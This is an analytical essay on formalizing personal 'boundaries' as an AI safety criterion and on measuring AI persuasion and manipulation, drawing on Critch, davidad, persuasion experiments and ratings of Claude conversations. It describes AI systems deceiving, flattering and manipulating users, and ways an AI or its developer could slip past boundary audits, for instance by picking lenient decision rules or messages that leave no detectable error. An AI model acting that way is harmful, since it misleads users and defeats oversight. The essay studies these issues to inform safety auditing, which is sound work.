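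Those proofs also assume that the diagram is right and that the AI pursues its objective optimally. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, because it starts from a given causal graph and works out what the agent has an incentive to do. The paper proposes measuring whether installing an incentive in a running system changes the system's behaviour. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would cap how far an AI system may shift someone's preferences, both in one step and in total, relative to a reference policy. The cap applies whether or not the AI had an incentive to cause the shift, but it requires a way to measure the shift.

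### Where the interventions could happen

Nobody may overwrite Ada's plans as an experiment, but an auditor could switch the AI off on randomly chosen days, which would give the total effect of 0.50. He could also unplug the device that overwrites her plans and leave the message in place, and her chance of accepting would fall from 0.70 to 0.60. But he would have to find the device first, and he couldn't use this method to test harmful actions that the AI might take but hasn't yet.

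*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that an agent without a true model of its environment has to carry out interventions physically to learn their results. Measuring natural effects requires more than this, because a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if someone explains how to carry out the interventions in practice (*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, 2012). In Pearl's example, the only way to learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if treated is to treat the patient, who then no longer counts as untreated.

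Over several steps, there are some effects that no experiment can measure. Suppose the AI disturbs Ada's sleep. Poor sleep affects what she notices the next morning, and also affects her planning without going through her senses. To measure only the second route, the auditor would need her to be well rested when she reads her messages and tired when she makes her plans, on the same morning. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their path-specific effects generally have this problem beyond a single step. Given further assumptions, a simulation can calculate the effects.

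So the auditor needs a model of Ada. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* lets the experimenter choose the boundary, the scale of observation and the length of the experiment, and its causal conclusions depend on a consistent simulator. Farquhar and colleagues add that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables, and that beliefs are hard to observe. Janzing and colleagues point out that if a combination of causes never occurs, even someone who knows the causal graph can't learn its effect from observation. For Ada's unused implant, the auditor has to get that part of the model from physiology, animal experiments or guesswork.

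Any error in the model carries over to the result. Suppose the auditor correctly observes that Ada accepts with probability 0.70, but his model predicts 0.50 for the new message alone when the true figure is 0.60. He will estimate the direct effect at 0.20, twice its true size, and q at 0.40 instead of 0.25. If the developer's model predicts 0.70 for the message alone, the developer will find no tampering.

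## Checking whether the agent still decides by its own rule

The surgeon in davidad's example changes a patient's body without going through her senses, so the operation is a crossing even though she has consented. To separate such crossings from violations, Critch describes how an agent normally decides, and calls a crossing a violation only if it makes that description false.

Critch's example is a pair of paramecia, Alex and Bailey. Paramecia are single-celled pond creatures that sometimes open their membranes to each other and exchange DNA. Suppose Alex opens its membrane without disrupting how Bailey decides, and Bailey opens up too. According to Critch, DNA has then crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. If Alex had broken in, the same DNA could have ended up in the same place, but Bailey would have had no part in the decision.

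### The decision rule and its error

A *decision rule*, r, takes an agent's current interior state, action and perception, and gives a probability for every possible next interior state and action. It may not take the environment as an input. Roughly, under Ada's rule, her next plan will be f(plan, message), apart from occasional slips. The rule only has to predict what she does, so an accurate description of a reckless gambler is a good decision rule even though the gambler decides badly.

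The *description error* measures how far r is from the true probabilities. Critch allows any formula that gives zero exactly when the two agree. One of his two examples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If someone gave an event probability p, they are surprised by log₂(1/p) bits when it happens. The KL divergence is how many more bits of surprise, on average, someone who predicts with r gets than someone who knows the true probabilities.

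Critch points out that zero error implies zero infiltration, since a rule that ignores the environment can't be exactly right if the environment has a direct effect. With KL divergence there is an exact relationship for other values too. Write s for Ada's present state (V, A, P), x for her next state and action (V′, A′), and e for the environment. Three sets of probabilities matter:

- T(x | s, e) is the truth, for someone who also knows the environment.
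- M(x | s) is her average behaviour in state s, over all the environments that occur with it.
- r(x | s) is the rule's prediction.

The extra surprise at any one step splits into two parts:

log₂ (T / r) = log₂ (T / M) + log₂ (M / r).

Now average each term over everything that can happen. The left side becomes the description error. The first term on the right becomes the improvement in predicting Ada that comes from knowing the environment as well as her own state, which is infiltration. The last term doesn't involve the environment at all. Its average is the KL divergence between Ada's average behaviour and the rule, or the rule's *misfit*. So

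description error = infiltration + misfit.

Neither part can be negative, so the error is never smaller than the infiltration. The equation holds at each step and for averages over time, but not when the maximum of each quantity is taken separately.

To check it, let the AI overwrite Ada's plan with probability q = 0.1, and let the rule give 99% to c, the plan that f would produce, and 1% to a slip. At half of the steps the coin agrees with c, her next plan is certain to be c, and the extra surprise is log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145 bits. At the other half she plans c with probability 0.9, and the extra surprise is

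0.9 log₂(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.01) = 0.208 bits.

The average is 0.111 bits. On the other side of the equation, infiltration is 0.052 bits. Her average behaviour is to plan c 95% of the time, so the misfit is

0.95 log₂(0.95/0.99) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.01) = 0.060 bits.

The two add up to 0.111, apart from rounding.

A rule that allows no slips has an infinite error here, because it gives a probability of zero to something that happens. The auditor therefore has to give events he considers impossible a small probability, and his choice affects the result. If he sets the probability of a slip at 0.1% instead of 1%, the error rises from 0.111 to 0.265 bits, even though the AI does the same thing.

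Critch's other example, the Wasserstein distance, avoids the infinity. It is the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If "accept" and "refuse" are a distance of 1 apart, the rule without slips has an error of 0.05, which is the probability that the AI changes Ada's plan. To apply it to a whole person, someone would have to decide how far apart any two of her possible states are. They could put death much further from her present state than a changed plan, which would help with the problem that bits don't measure harm. But most of the moral judgement would then go into choosing the distances.

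### What the misfit adds

The misfit is most useful when infiltration is zero. In all the cases below, the AI tampers at every step and the rule allows 1% slips. In the first three, the AI's choice differs from Ada's own half the time. All figures are in bits.

| What the AI does | Infiltration | Misfit | Description error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces her plan with a coin flip | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
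| Replaces her plan with a coin flip and shows her the coin | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Always replaces her plan with "accept" | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Reverses every plan | 0 | 6.64 | 6.64 |

An auditor who knows Ada's rule can therefore detect the AI that shows her its coin and the AI that never varies, without experimenting on anyone. This seems to me the main attraction of the approach, though nearly all the difficulty is in knowing her rule.

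This check still misses one kind of control. Suppose the AI works out what Ada would plan and writes that plan into her head. Her rule still predicts her perfectly, so the AI doesn't increase the error. By Critch's criterion, this probably isn't a violation, at least until the AI starts to disagree with her.

### Consent

The equation causes a problem in the paramecia example. Bailey's new DNA carries many bits, and they all count as infiltration if Bailey didn't perceive them beforehand. The description error must be at least that large, so it is large at the moment of exchange whether Bailey opened up or Alex broke in. Critch therefore can't mean a low error when he talks about respecting a rule. He seems to mean instead that Bailey's rule led it to open up and that the rule continues to operate.

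Letting the boundary change could reduce the error. While Bailey's membrane is open, the incoming DNA would count as a perception, and during Ada's operation the scalpel would count as a permitted channel. But then anything the surgeon does through the incision comes in by a permitted channel, including the removal of a healthy kidney. To exclude that, Ada's rule would need to include the terms of her consent, so that losing the tumour fits the rule but losing the kidney doesn't. Nobody has written down such a rule, which is roughly what Critch's "boundary protocols" would have to supply.

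Critch's two conditions can also conflict. A commenter under *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asked whether euthanasia is always a violation if bodily boundaries rest on the continuation of life. Suppose Ada is dying and, after months of thought, asks a doctor to end her life. The doctor's act meets one condition, because Ada's own rule led her to open her boundary. It fails the other, because Critch wants a rule to fit over a stretch of time during which the agent's choices must not invalidate it, and Ada's rule stops operating when she dies. People who disagree about euthanasia will disagree about which condition should take priority.

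The same commenter asked which toxins, and how much of them, you can feed someone before it becomes a violation, giving examples from the carbon dioxide in a person's breath to a lot of alcohol. Description error at least gives a scale for comparing these. If Ada normally slips 1% of the time and an evening's wine raises that to 5%, the error per decision rises from 0 to 0.060 bits, while a friend's breath in the same room makes no measurable difference. The error is the same whether or not she poured the wine herself.

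In *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Lakin accepts that consent removes the conflict in the surgeon's case, but adds that consent "does not always nullify membrane violations". Deception is a likely example. If an AI system shows Ada a forged scan and she agrees to an operation she doesn't need, her rule still fits, because she has decided as she always does, from what she perceived. If the AI drugs her first so that she will agree to anything, the rule's error appears when the drug takes effect. But the drugged state is then part of her interior, and a rule detailed enough to cover how people behave on that drug would predict her signature. An auditor would therefore have to test the hours before she signed against a rule for Ada when sober.

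### davidad's definition

In January 2024 a commenter under *Agent membranes and formalizing safety* listed seven cases and asked what it means to "pierce" a membrane, Lakin's preferred term for a boundary. In reply, davidad gave a definition that resembles Critch's but puts more weight on comparison. The discussion site LessWrong includes the reply in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, and Lakin's compilation also credits it to him.

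According to davidad, something pierces a boundary if it makes the prediction error of the abstract causal model representing that boundary higher than it would otherwise have been. He measures this error relative to the best model that divides the world into the same variables but allows any influence to cross the boundary.

For Ada, the abstract model predicts her next plan and action from her present plan, action and perception. The rival model may also use the AI's bit. Comparing the two cancels out her ordinary unpredictability, because an action she takes on a whim is equally surprising under both. davidad doesn't say how to score predictions. If we score them by surprise, the gap between the two models' scores is exactly Critch's description error with KL divergence.

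The word "counterfactually" adds a second comparison, with what would have happened if the AI had not acted. When q = 0.1, the gap is 0.111 bits. Without the AI it is 0.0145 bits, because the rule allows for slips that Ada never makes. By this definition, the AI pierces her boundary by the difference, 0.097 bits per step.

### Seven test cases

davidad applied the definition to all seven cases, without calculations.

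| Case | Pierced? | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Talking, which distracts someone | Probably not | Ordinary speech uses the normal route through the senses |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | The AI needs separate goals, such as providing food |
| Not sharing a cure with a dying person | Definitely not | An omission is not a counterfactual impact |
| Sealing someone's house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
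| Giving someone food they would have bought anyway | Probably not | The person has the usual control over whether to accept |
| Offering a bad trade that someone will accept because of an advertisement they just saw | Definitely not | The offer exploits tendencies that nobody has counterfactually corrupted |
| Showing them the advertisement oneself | Maybe | It depends on whether the advertisement works like normal human influence |

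He makes two exceptions for sound. It pierces the boundary if it does damage, by which he means a change inside the person that isn't well modelled as a mental state. A ruptured eardrum is damage in this sense. Sound also does so if it goes beyond the "operating conditions" that the abstract model covers. Another commenter reached a similar position by appealing to custom, holding that people should mostly learn to be less distractible but that society rightly blames whoever blows an airhorn in someone's ear.

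The verdict on food is the hardest to accept, because an AI system could starve a city without piercing anyone's boundary. davidad accepts this, and it is his reason for adding constructive tasks to the safety rules. Another commenter suggested that property rights could cover the case if boundaries extend that far, but someone replied that the food belongs to a farmer, not to the person who starves. That reply seems right, though in practice an AI that destroyed the farms would probably violate the farmers' boundaries.

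The concrete is the most revealing case, because Critch's description error doesn't obviously give davidad's answer. Ada sees the concrete, gives up on leaving and stays indoors, as her rule predicts she will when she perceives a wall, so the error is about zero. davidad gets a different result because his abstract model also includes the fact that people in general have a good deal of control over where they are. So he counts taking away a normal human power as piercing, as well as bypassing the senses. This makes the definition more protective but harder to write down, because someone has to list the normal powers.

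He adds that if the person is already effectively a prisoner, more concrete creates no additional prediction error. This follows from the definition, but it gives the least protection to the people who have lost the most. Similarly, if one AI system already replaces all of Ada's plans with coin flips, a second system that substitutes its own coin adds no error, so it hasn't pierced her boundary.

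davidad himself calls advertising "a weak point of the «boundaries» concept". An advertisement passes if the model of typical human interaction predicts its effect on the viewer, and typical advertising is, in his view, already pretty bad. Persuasion far beyond what people have met before would fail, but he doesn't rely on this and wants additional criteria against psychological harm. He mentions two possibilities:

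- Forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all. Human-level AI supervisors in a sandbox would reject any proposed action that they could meaningfully interpret as a message with non-trivial content.
- Use a criterion for deception that he credits to a writer called Mariven. This means modelling people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which he says is certainly not completely accurate science.

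A commenter replied that the ban is probably "not on the table", since countries already use such systems as weapons in economic warfare, and advertisers have a direct incentive to violate people's boundaries. In another of his comments, davidad suggests that some valuable work might be possible under strict limits. For example, robots might install solar panels and talk to people only by following a highly structured script. A ban on messages would rule out the chatbots that most people now think of as AI.

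### Who chooses the rule

Critch leaves the family of possible rules open. It could be all the rules a certain neural network can represent, or rules that update beliefs on the evidence and then pick an action that is good enough. Ada's rule would be whichever member of the family fits her best over some period.

If the family of rules is large enough, this can defeat the purpose. The best possible rule is always M, the agent's average behaviour, because its misfit is zero. When q = 0.1, a rule that allows Ada 5% slips has an error of only 0.052 bits, which is just the infiltration. A developer who wanted a low score would defend that rule by arguing that Ada has always been a little erratic. If the AI makes her accept every offer, the rule "Ada accepts every offer" has no error. An auditor who can choose any rule after the fact therefore measures only infiltration, and misses whatever infiltration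 misses.

Insisting on simple rules would make this worse, since "accept everything" is much simpler than any rule a real person follows. Requiring one rule for the periods before and after the AI arrived doesn't necessarily help either. Critch's interior contains every detail of Ada's insides, including any implant the AI works through, so the single rule could be "with an implant, accept; without one, use f".

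The auditor could instead fix Ada's rule before she interacts with the AI, but this requires a source for the rule. A rule estimated from her past behaviour would include the effects of any earlier manipulation. She could write the rule herself, as people write instructions for their medical care, but people aren't very good at predicting what they will do. If she meant to go to the gym one evening and didn't, that would count as an error.

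davidad's reasons suggest a third source, since he refers repeatedly to what is typical of people. A model of the typical person is easier to obtain than a model of Ada, and nobody can tailor it to excuse a particular AI system. However, it fits unusual people badly. Suppose Ada is an eccentric who decides differently from the typical person in one situation out of five. With 1% slips, the typical rule has an error of 1.34 bits per step. If an AI system drugs her so that she always decides like everybody else, the error falls to 0.0145. The drug has made her more predictable, so under the definition as davidad states it, nothing has pierced her boundary.

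### Learning and growing up

A rule fixed in advance goes out of date. Suppose Ada loses money on a deal and from then on decides differently in one situation out of twenty. Nobody has tampered with her and infiltration is zero. But in those situations the old rule gives only 1% to what she now does, so the error is

0.95 × 0.0145 + 0.05 × 6.64 = 0.35 bits,

about three times as much as when the AI overwrites her plan at one step in ten. Random departures would have cost much less: if she departed from the rule 5% of the time in every situation, the error would be 0.060 bits. Description error penalises a consistent change of mind more heavily than occasional confusion, and consistent changes of mind are what education is supposed to produce.

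davidad's counterfactual comparison removes some of this. If Ada would have lost the money whether or not the AI existed, the change in her is present on both sides and cancels. It doesn't cancel if an AI tutor taught her to recognise bad deals. Measured against her old rule, the tutor has then pierced her boundary by 0.33 bits per step, even though every lesson reached her through her eyes and ears.

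One way to fix this is to put learning into the rule. Critch's framework allows this, because a rule can store what the agent has learned in the agent's interior and use it at the next step. Ada's rule would then describe how she revises her habits in response to what she perceives, and both the loss and the lessons would fit it. But the auditor would need a theory of how she learns that holds for years, and for a child it would have to cover adolescence. A theory loose enough to allow for a religious conversion or a first love would probably also allow for a good deal of indoctrination.

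Illness and self-neglect also raise the description error. Critch requires the agent's own choices to preserve the rule's validity, so someone who drinks until they can no longer think clearly has a high error without any outside interference. This requirement is reasonable in a definition of a living system, which has to keep itself going. But an auditor can't use a high error as evidence against an AI system until they have separated the AI's share from other causes, by intervention or by davidad's comparison.

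### The cell that lets in a virus

Another commenter under *Agent membranes and formalizing safety* raised a harder case. Viruses generally don't break through the cell membrane, and the cell takes some of them in, "albeit against their better judgement". Is that a violation? If so, how can we distinguish it from taking in nutrients without appealing to what the cell prefers? davidad's list of verdicts doesn't cover this case.

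There is no difference at the moment of entry, because the cell takes in whatever fits the receptors on its surface. A virus that fits comes in by the cell's own rule, just as Bailey's DNA did. The difference appears afterwards, and only under some descriptions of the cell. If its rule is "take in food, repair damage, divide", the rule still fits after a meal but fails once the cell has turned to making viruses. If its rule is "carry out whatever genetic instructions are inside", the rule fits equally well after a meal and after an infection, until the cell bursts.

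So the more accurate rule gives the wrong answer. The rough rule works because it describes a cell that maintains itself, and Critch's definition of a living system points towards rules of that kind. But rough rules also give wrong answers. While a human hand forms in the womb, the cells between the fingers kill themselves. "Repair damage, divide" predicts their behavior very badly, even though nothing has gone wrong.

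The case is probably so hard because the commenter rules out using preferences. A rule about self-maintenance comes close to specifying a cell's purpose, and a rule about how Ada would decide if nobody deceived her comes close to specifying what she wants. Critch hoped that boundaries could be more fundamental than preferences, but choosing a rule reintroduces something very like preferences.

Another commenter makes a similar objection to the whole programme. They suspect that any definition of a membrane will either leave easy ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing it, or cover so much that people pierce each other's membranes all the time. In the second case, everything depends on "implied consent" and the membrane adds nothing. Critch's decision rule does look a lot like a formula for implied consent, but I think the boundary is still useful because it picks out the influences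 that reached Ada without giving her a chance to decide about them. An auditor who wants to know what she would have agreed to can start with those influences.

Another participant described hurting a man called Steve by creating minds he would care about and tormenting them without his ever finding out. Nothing inside Steve's boundary changes, so his rule fits as well as before and no prediction about him would reveal the harm. This is less of a problem if the tormented minds have protected boundaries themselves, but the method would still work against a safety rule that protects only human beings.

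These tests also can't detect an AI that uses an accurate rule for its own ends. If r predicts what Ada will plan after any message, an AI system that has r can search thousands of messages for one that will make her accept. When she reads it, she decides as r predicts, so the description error doesn't rise.

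## Measuring influence that arrives through the senses

An AI system can change what a person does by finding the right message, without using a drug or an electrode. Suppose Ada accepts the offer with probability 0.2 after an ordinary message and 0.9 after one the AI has picked for her. Even if the AI's message is entirely false, infiltration is zero because the message reaches her through her perception.

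A commenter on Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* made this objection in computer security terms, where the "attack surface" is the set of inputs an attacker could use. The commenter said it "doesn't help very much" to know that a hijacker can reach you only through the attack surface and not by some unforeseen route. Lakin agreed and hoped a later proposal of his would address it.

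The same commenter pointed out that someone who thinks hard about a hostile environment may piece together a harmful idea from clues and guesses, like a computer user who writes a malicious program and then runs it on their own machine. A filter on incoming messages wouldn't catch the idea, because it never arrived as a message. Lakin replied that only the defender can reliably take responsibility for preventing this. The commenter thought that people don't understand their own minds well enough to do so, and that in a superintelligent environment that doesn't make their input safe for them, the only responsible course might be to "go completely blind for a very long time". People who want to keep reading messages in such an environment need a way to measure how the messages affect them.

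### The size of a change of mind

The simplest measure is the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.7. The KL divergence, which also scores decision rules, gives

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.8) = 1.65 bits.

This is the average extra surprise for someone who expects Ada to respond as she would to the ordinary message. Comparing the AI's message with a different baseline, such as silence, could change both numbers.

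KL divergence gives more weight to acts that were very unlikely before. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 counts for 0.03 bits, while raising one from 0.001 to 0.1 counts for 0.53 bits, although the difference is about 0.1 in both cases. This is probably an advantage in a safety rule, since an AI is usually more alarming when it talks people into things they would almost never do.

But neither measure depends on whether the change was good for Ada. Suppose the offer is a fraud and the probability that she accepts it is 0.9. The AI explains the fraud, and the probability falls to 0.2. The difference is again 0.7, and the KL divergence is 1.97 bits. So an AI that saves Ada from a fraud gets a higher KL divergence than one that talks her into it.

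Researchers have also used this kind of measure as a reward. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained artificial agents to influence each other. At each step, an agent simulates other actions it could have taken and works out how a second agent would have responded to each. It then averages these responses, weighted by how likely it was to take each action. Its reward is the KL divergence between the second agent's response to the actual action and this average:

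influence = Σ p(response | action) log₂ [p(response | action) / average p(response)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Over many steps, the average reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, given what the second agent observes.

If the AI sends Ada the ordinary and the persuasive message equally often, her average probability of accepting is 0.55, and the persuasive message has an influence of 0.42 bits. If the AI sends the persuasive message 99% of the time, the average rises to 0.893 and the influence of that message falls to 0.0004 bits. If the AI always sends the persuasive message, its influence is zero, because the average equals her probability of accepting after that message. Infiltration fails in the same way when tampering never varies, and the auditor can again fix this by choosing the weights.

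Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games in which agents gather apples. In one, an influential agent learned to move only when going after an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements whether there was an apple beyond their field of view. In both games, groups with the reward eventually collected significantly more apples than groups without it.

In another experiment, the agents could also send messages. Jaques and colleagues argue that influential messages must be useful to the listener, because the listener is free to ignore them and learns only from its own rewards. This argument holds only if the listener plays the same game often enough to learn which messages are worth following. Ada may receive only one such offer in her life, and an AI system may have practised on a great many people before her.

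### Changed preferences and lost options

Later work treated influence as something to limit. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict how a recommendation system would change what its users like, before anyone deploys it:

1. Train a model on records of what users were shown and what they chose. Given an assumed rule for how people choose according to their preferences, the model estimates each user's preferences at the next step.
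2. Simulate the same users with the new recommendation system.
3. Compare the predicted preferences with "safe" ones, such as those the users would have developed if they had received random recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues measure the distance by taking each item a user picks and subtracting its value under the safe preferences from its value under the shifted ones. Suppose Ada picks a boxing video that she now values at 8 points but would have valued at 2 after random recommendations. That video adds 6 points to the distance. The formula covers only what she picks, so the distance doesn't change if the system puts her off opera and she never picks any. They point out that other formulas could easily replace theirs.

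They tried the method on simulated users. A system trained to maximise long-term engagement drove everyone's preferences towards the same point, and a short-sighted system did so less strongly. On their measure, the long-term system scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a system with a penalty for shifting preferences. The simulated users followed an existing mathematical model of how preferences change, so these results don't show how much real people's preferences would shift.

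The following year, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) questioned whether safe preferences avoid value judgements, since people left to themselves may become more polarised. Despite this problem, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also relies on a reference policy to cap preference shifts.

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future. In information theory, it is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later perceptions. If Ada's answer determines whether a deal goes ahead, and she can see the outcome, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If the deal goes ahead half the time even when she refuses, she has only 0.32 bits. Jaques and colleagues describe their influence reward as a social form of empowerment.

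The persuasive message doesn't reduce Ada's empowerment. She is now 90% likely to accept, but a refusal would still work, so she still has 1 bit. Her empowerment falls only if the AI persuades her to give up later choices, for example by signing a contract that lets it decide everything for her. But a mortgage or a promise to a friend also closes off options. An AI could even increase Ada's empowerment by giving her money while lying about how to spend it.

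### Persuasion in experiments

Ada reads one message and either accepts or refuses, so nobody can observe her probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 directly. An auditor has to estimate them by modeling her or by randomly assigning messages to many people like her. Randomized experiments have become much larger, and their results have changed. A 2023 review of earlier studies found that AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average.

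*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered persuasion experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated it again. The experimenters randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Conversations with persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes.

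| Human persuaders | Effect compared with neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This didn't improve their results significantly. Limiting the AI to about 50 words per message and delaying its replies by about a minute and a half, to match the debaters, removed its lead. Without these constraints, it averaged 294 words and replied in under a second.

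The amount of information seems to explain much of the lead. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People could hardly tell when they were being told false things, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

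These ratings aren't probabilities, but one result is close to the measure we used for Ada. Among people who opposed a proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The KL divergence between 0.48 and the human figures is 0.06 to 0.20 bits, much smaller than the 1.65 bits in Ada's case.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI system or a professional canvasser. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. A donation is stronger evidence of influence than a rating, but £1 is a small amount, and we can't infer from this experiment whether the same AI could persuade someone to make a large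 financial decision, such as remortgaging their house.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, though nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

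Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that the conversations caused the shifts, but the results are only averages. An average shift of 14 points could mean that everyone moved by 14 points or that one person in seven moved by 100. The experiments also used strangers who had chosen to take part in online surveys. A person's friends might compare better with an AI as persuaders than strangers did, and people who avoid such surveys might respond differently to both human and AI persuaders.

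### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied people using an AI system for their own purposes. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The two lead researchers work at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

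They define someone as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgements are not authentically their own;
- their actions don't fit their values.

Situational empowerment is unrelated to empowerment measured in bits. Ada could have every option open to her and still be situationally disempowered because she believed a lie, while a prisoner with few options could be situationally empowered. In one of their examples, a person must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first, or draft a public comment that misrepresents their view.

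Someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. A doctor who controls a patient's treatment has the potential to disempower the patient, whether or not the doctor abuses that control. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

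They also checked the same conversation for signs that the harm had occurred, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The ratings are also approximate. The larger model came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a generous standard on a scale with only four levels.

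The study also had no comparison group. It measures how often worrying conversations occur, but it can't show how much Claude changed anyone, because nobody knows what the same people would have believed or done without Claude.

It does reveal a gap in measures that depend on the size of a shift. Claude rarely fabricated things. It most often distorted reality by agreeing emphatically with what the user already believed, including elaborate stories of persecution. Suppose Ada is 90% sure about accepting a bad offer and asks Claude whether she is right, and Claude enthusiastically approves. If she is still 90% sure afterwards, the shift is 0 bits. If an honest answer would have brought her down to 50%, the approval made a difference of 0.53 bits. An auditor who compares only her views before and after the conversation will miss that difference.

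### When the shift is the same

Suppose four different messages would each raise Ada's chance of accepting from 0.2 to 0.9:

- an honest valuation showing that the offer is generous;
- a forged valuation;
- true stories about people who lost money by refusing such offers, with nothing about the many who gained;
- a long stream of flattery, late at night, when she is tired.

Each produces a shift of 1.65 bits, but most people would call only the first one fair persuasion.

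Carroll and colleagues object to the conservative position that all intentional influence on people is manipulation, because almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, often usefully. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises is useless unless it changes what students believe, and students can ask for that change. A news service that keeps people informed also changes their views. Carroll and colleagues organise definitions of manipulation around incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find difficulties with all four.

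Intent would distinguish an AI that manipulates systematically from one that does so by chance. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. An AI that earns a commission when Ada accepts might meet all these conditions. An auditor could make the commission independent of her answer and see whether the message changes. But a language model may also manipulate people without gaining anything, because it learned to write from novels full of manipulative characters. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which also includes intent in its account of manipulation, points out that it is unclear what counts as reasoning or planning in an AI system. Laws differ on intent too. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation has to be intentional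 in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

Intent also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. A doctor who urges Ada to have her tumour removed intends to change her mind.

*Covertness* is how unaware a person is of the way an AI system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. If the person knows about the influence, it is persuasion when they agree to it and coercion when they don't. It is hard to decide what a person has to know for the influence not to be covert. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so the influence was covert in at least that way. However, other researchers have found no sign that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. If a label is enough to turn manipulation into persuasion, the difference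 between the two may have no effect on what people believe.

An auditor could also ask Ada whether she noticed the attempt, but the question might prompt her to say yes. The system's developers may not know what it was doing either.

Checking for false statements would catch the forged valuation. Hackenburg and colleagues automated this check with software that extracted each claim and searched the web for evidence. Such a check might not catch the one-sided stories. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop you boarding a plane by telling you about recent crashes, all of which really happened.

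Perhaps manipulation depends on whether the message gave Ada a chance to think. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), persuasion can work through reasons a person can consciously evaluate, whereas manipulation often exploits emotions and mental weaknesses to get past that scrutiny. The late-night flattery fits this description of manipulation well. Graphic pictures of the damage from smoking also work on the emotions and may tell smokers nothing new, but Carroll and colleagues note that these pictures don't seem clearly manipulative.

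The experiments provide some indirect evidence about whether AI systems get past scrutiny. Long messages that arrive instantly may leave people less time to think of objections. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if this explained the AI's persuasiveness, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. Instead, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect. This evidence is weak because the remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

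We could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of the change. Carroll and colleagues find this promising because it relies on what users say they want. It works for some of the cases in *Who's in Charge?*, where people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. A typical reaction was "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them mostly kept believing them. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with signs of distorted beliefs received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ada is therefore more likely to approve of a change when the AI has deceived her more completely.

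Asking Ada beforehand avoids this, since the AI hasn't yet had a chance to change her answer. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking Facebook users how much time they would want to spend on the site next month. Ada could similarly say that she wants to hear arguments about the offer but no flattery, or that she wants to wait overnight before accepting. An auditor could then check whether the AI complied, without defining manipulation. But Ada can only rule out methods she has thought of, and a company that profits when she accepts has a reason not to ask.

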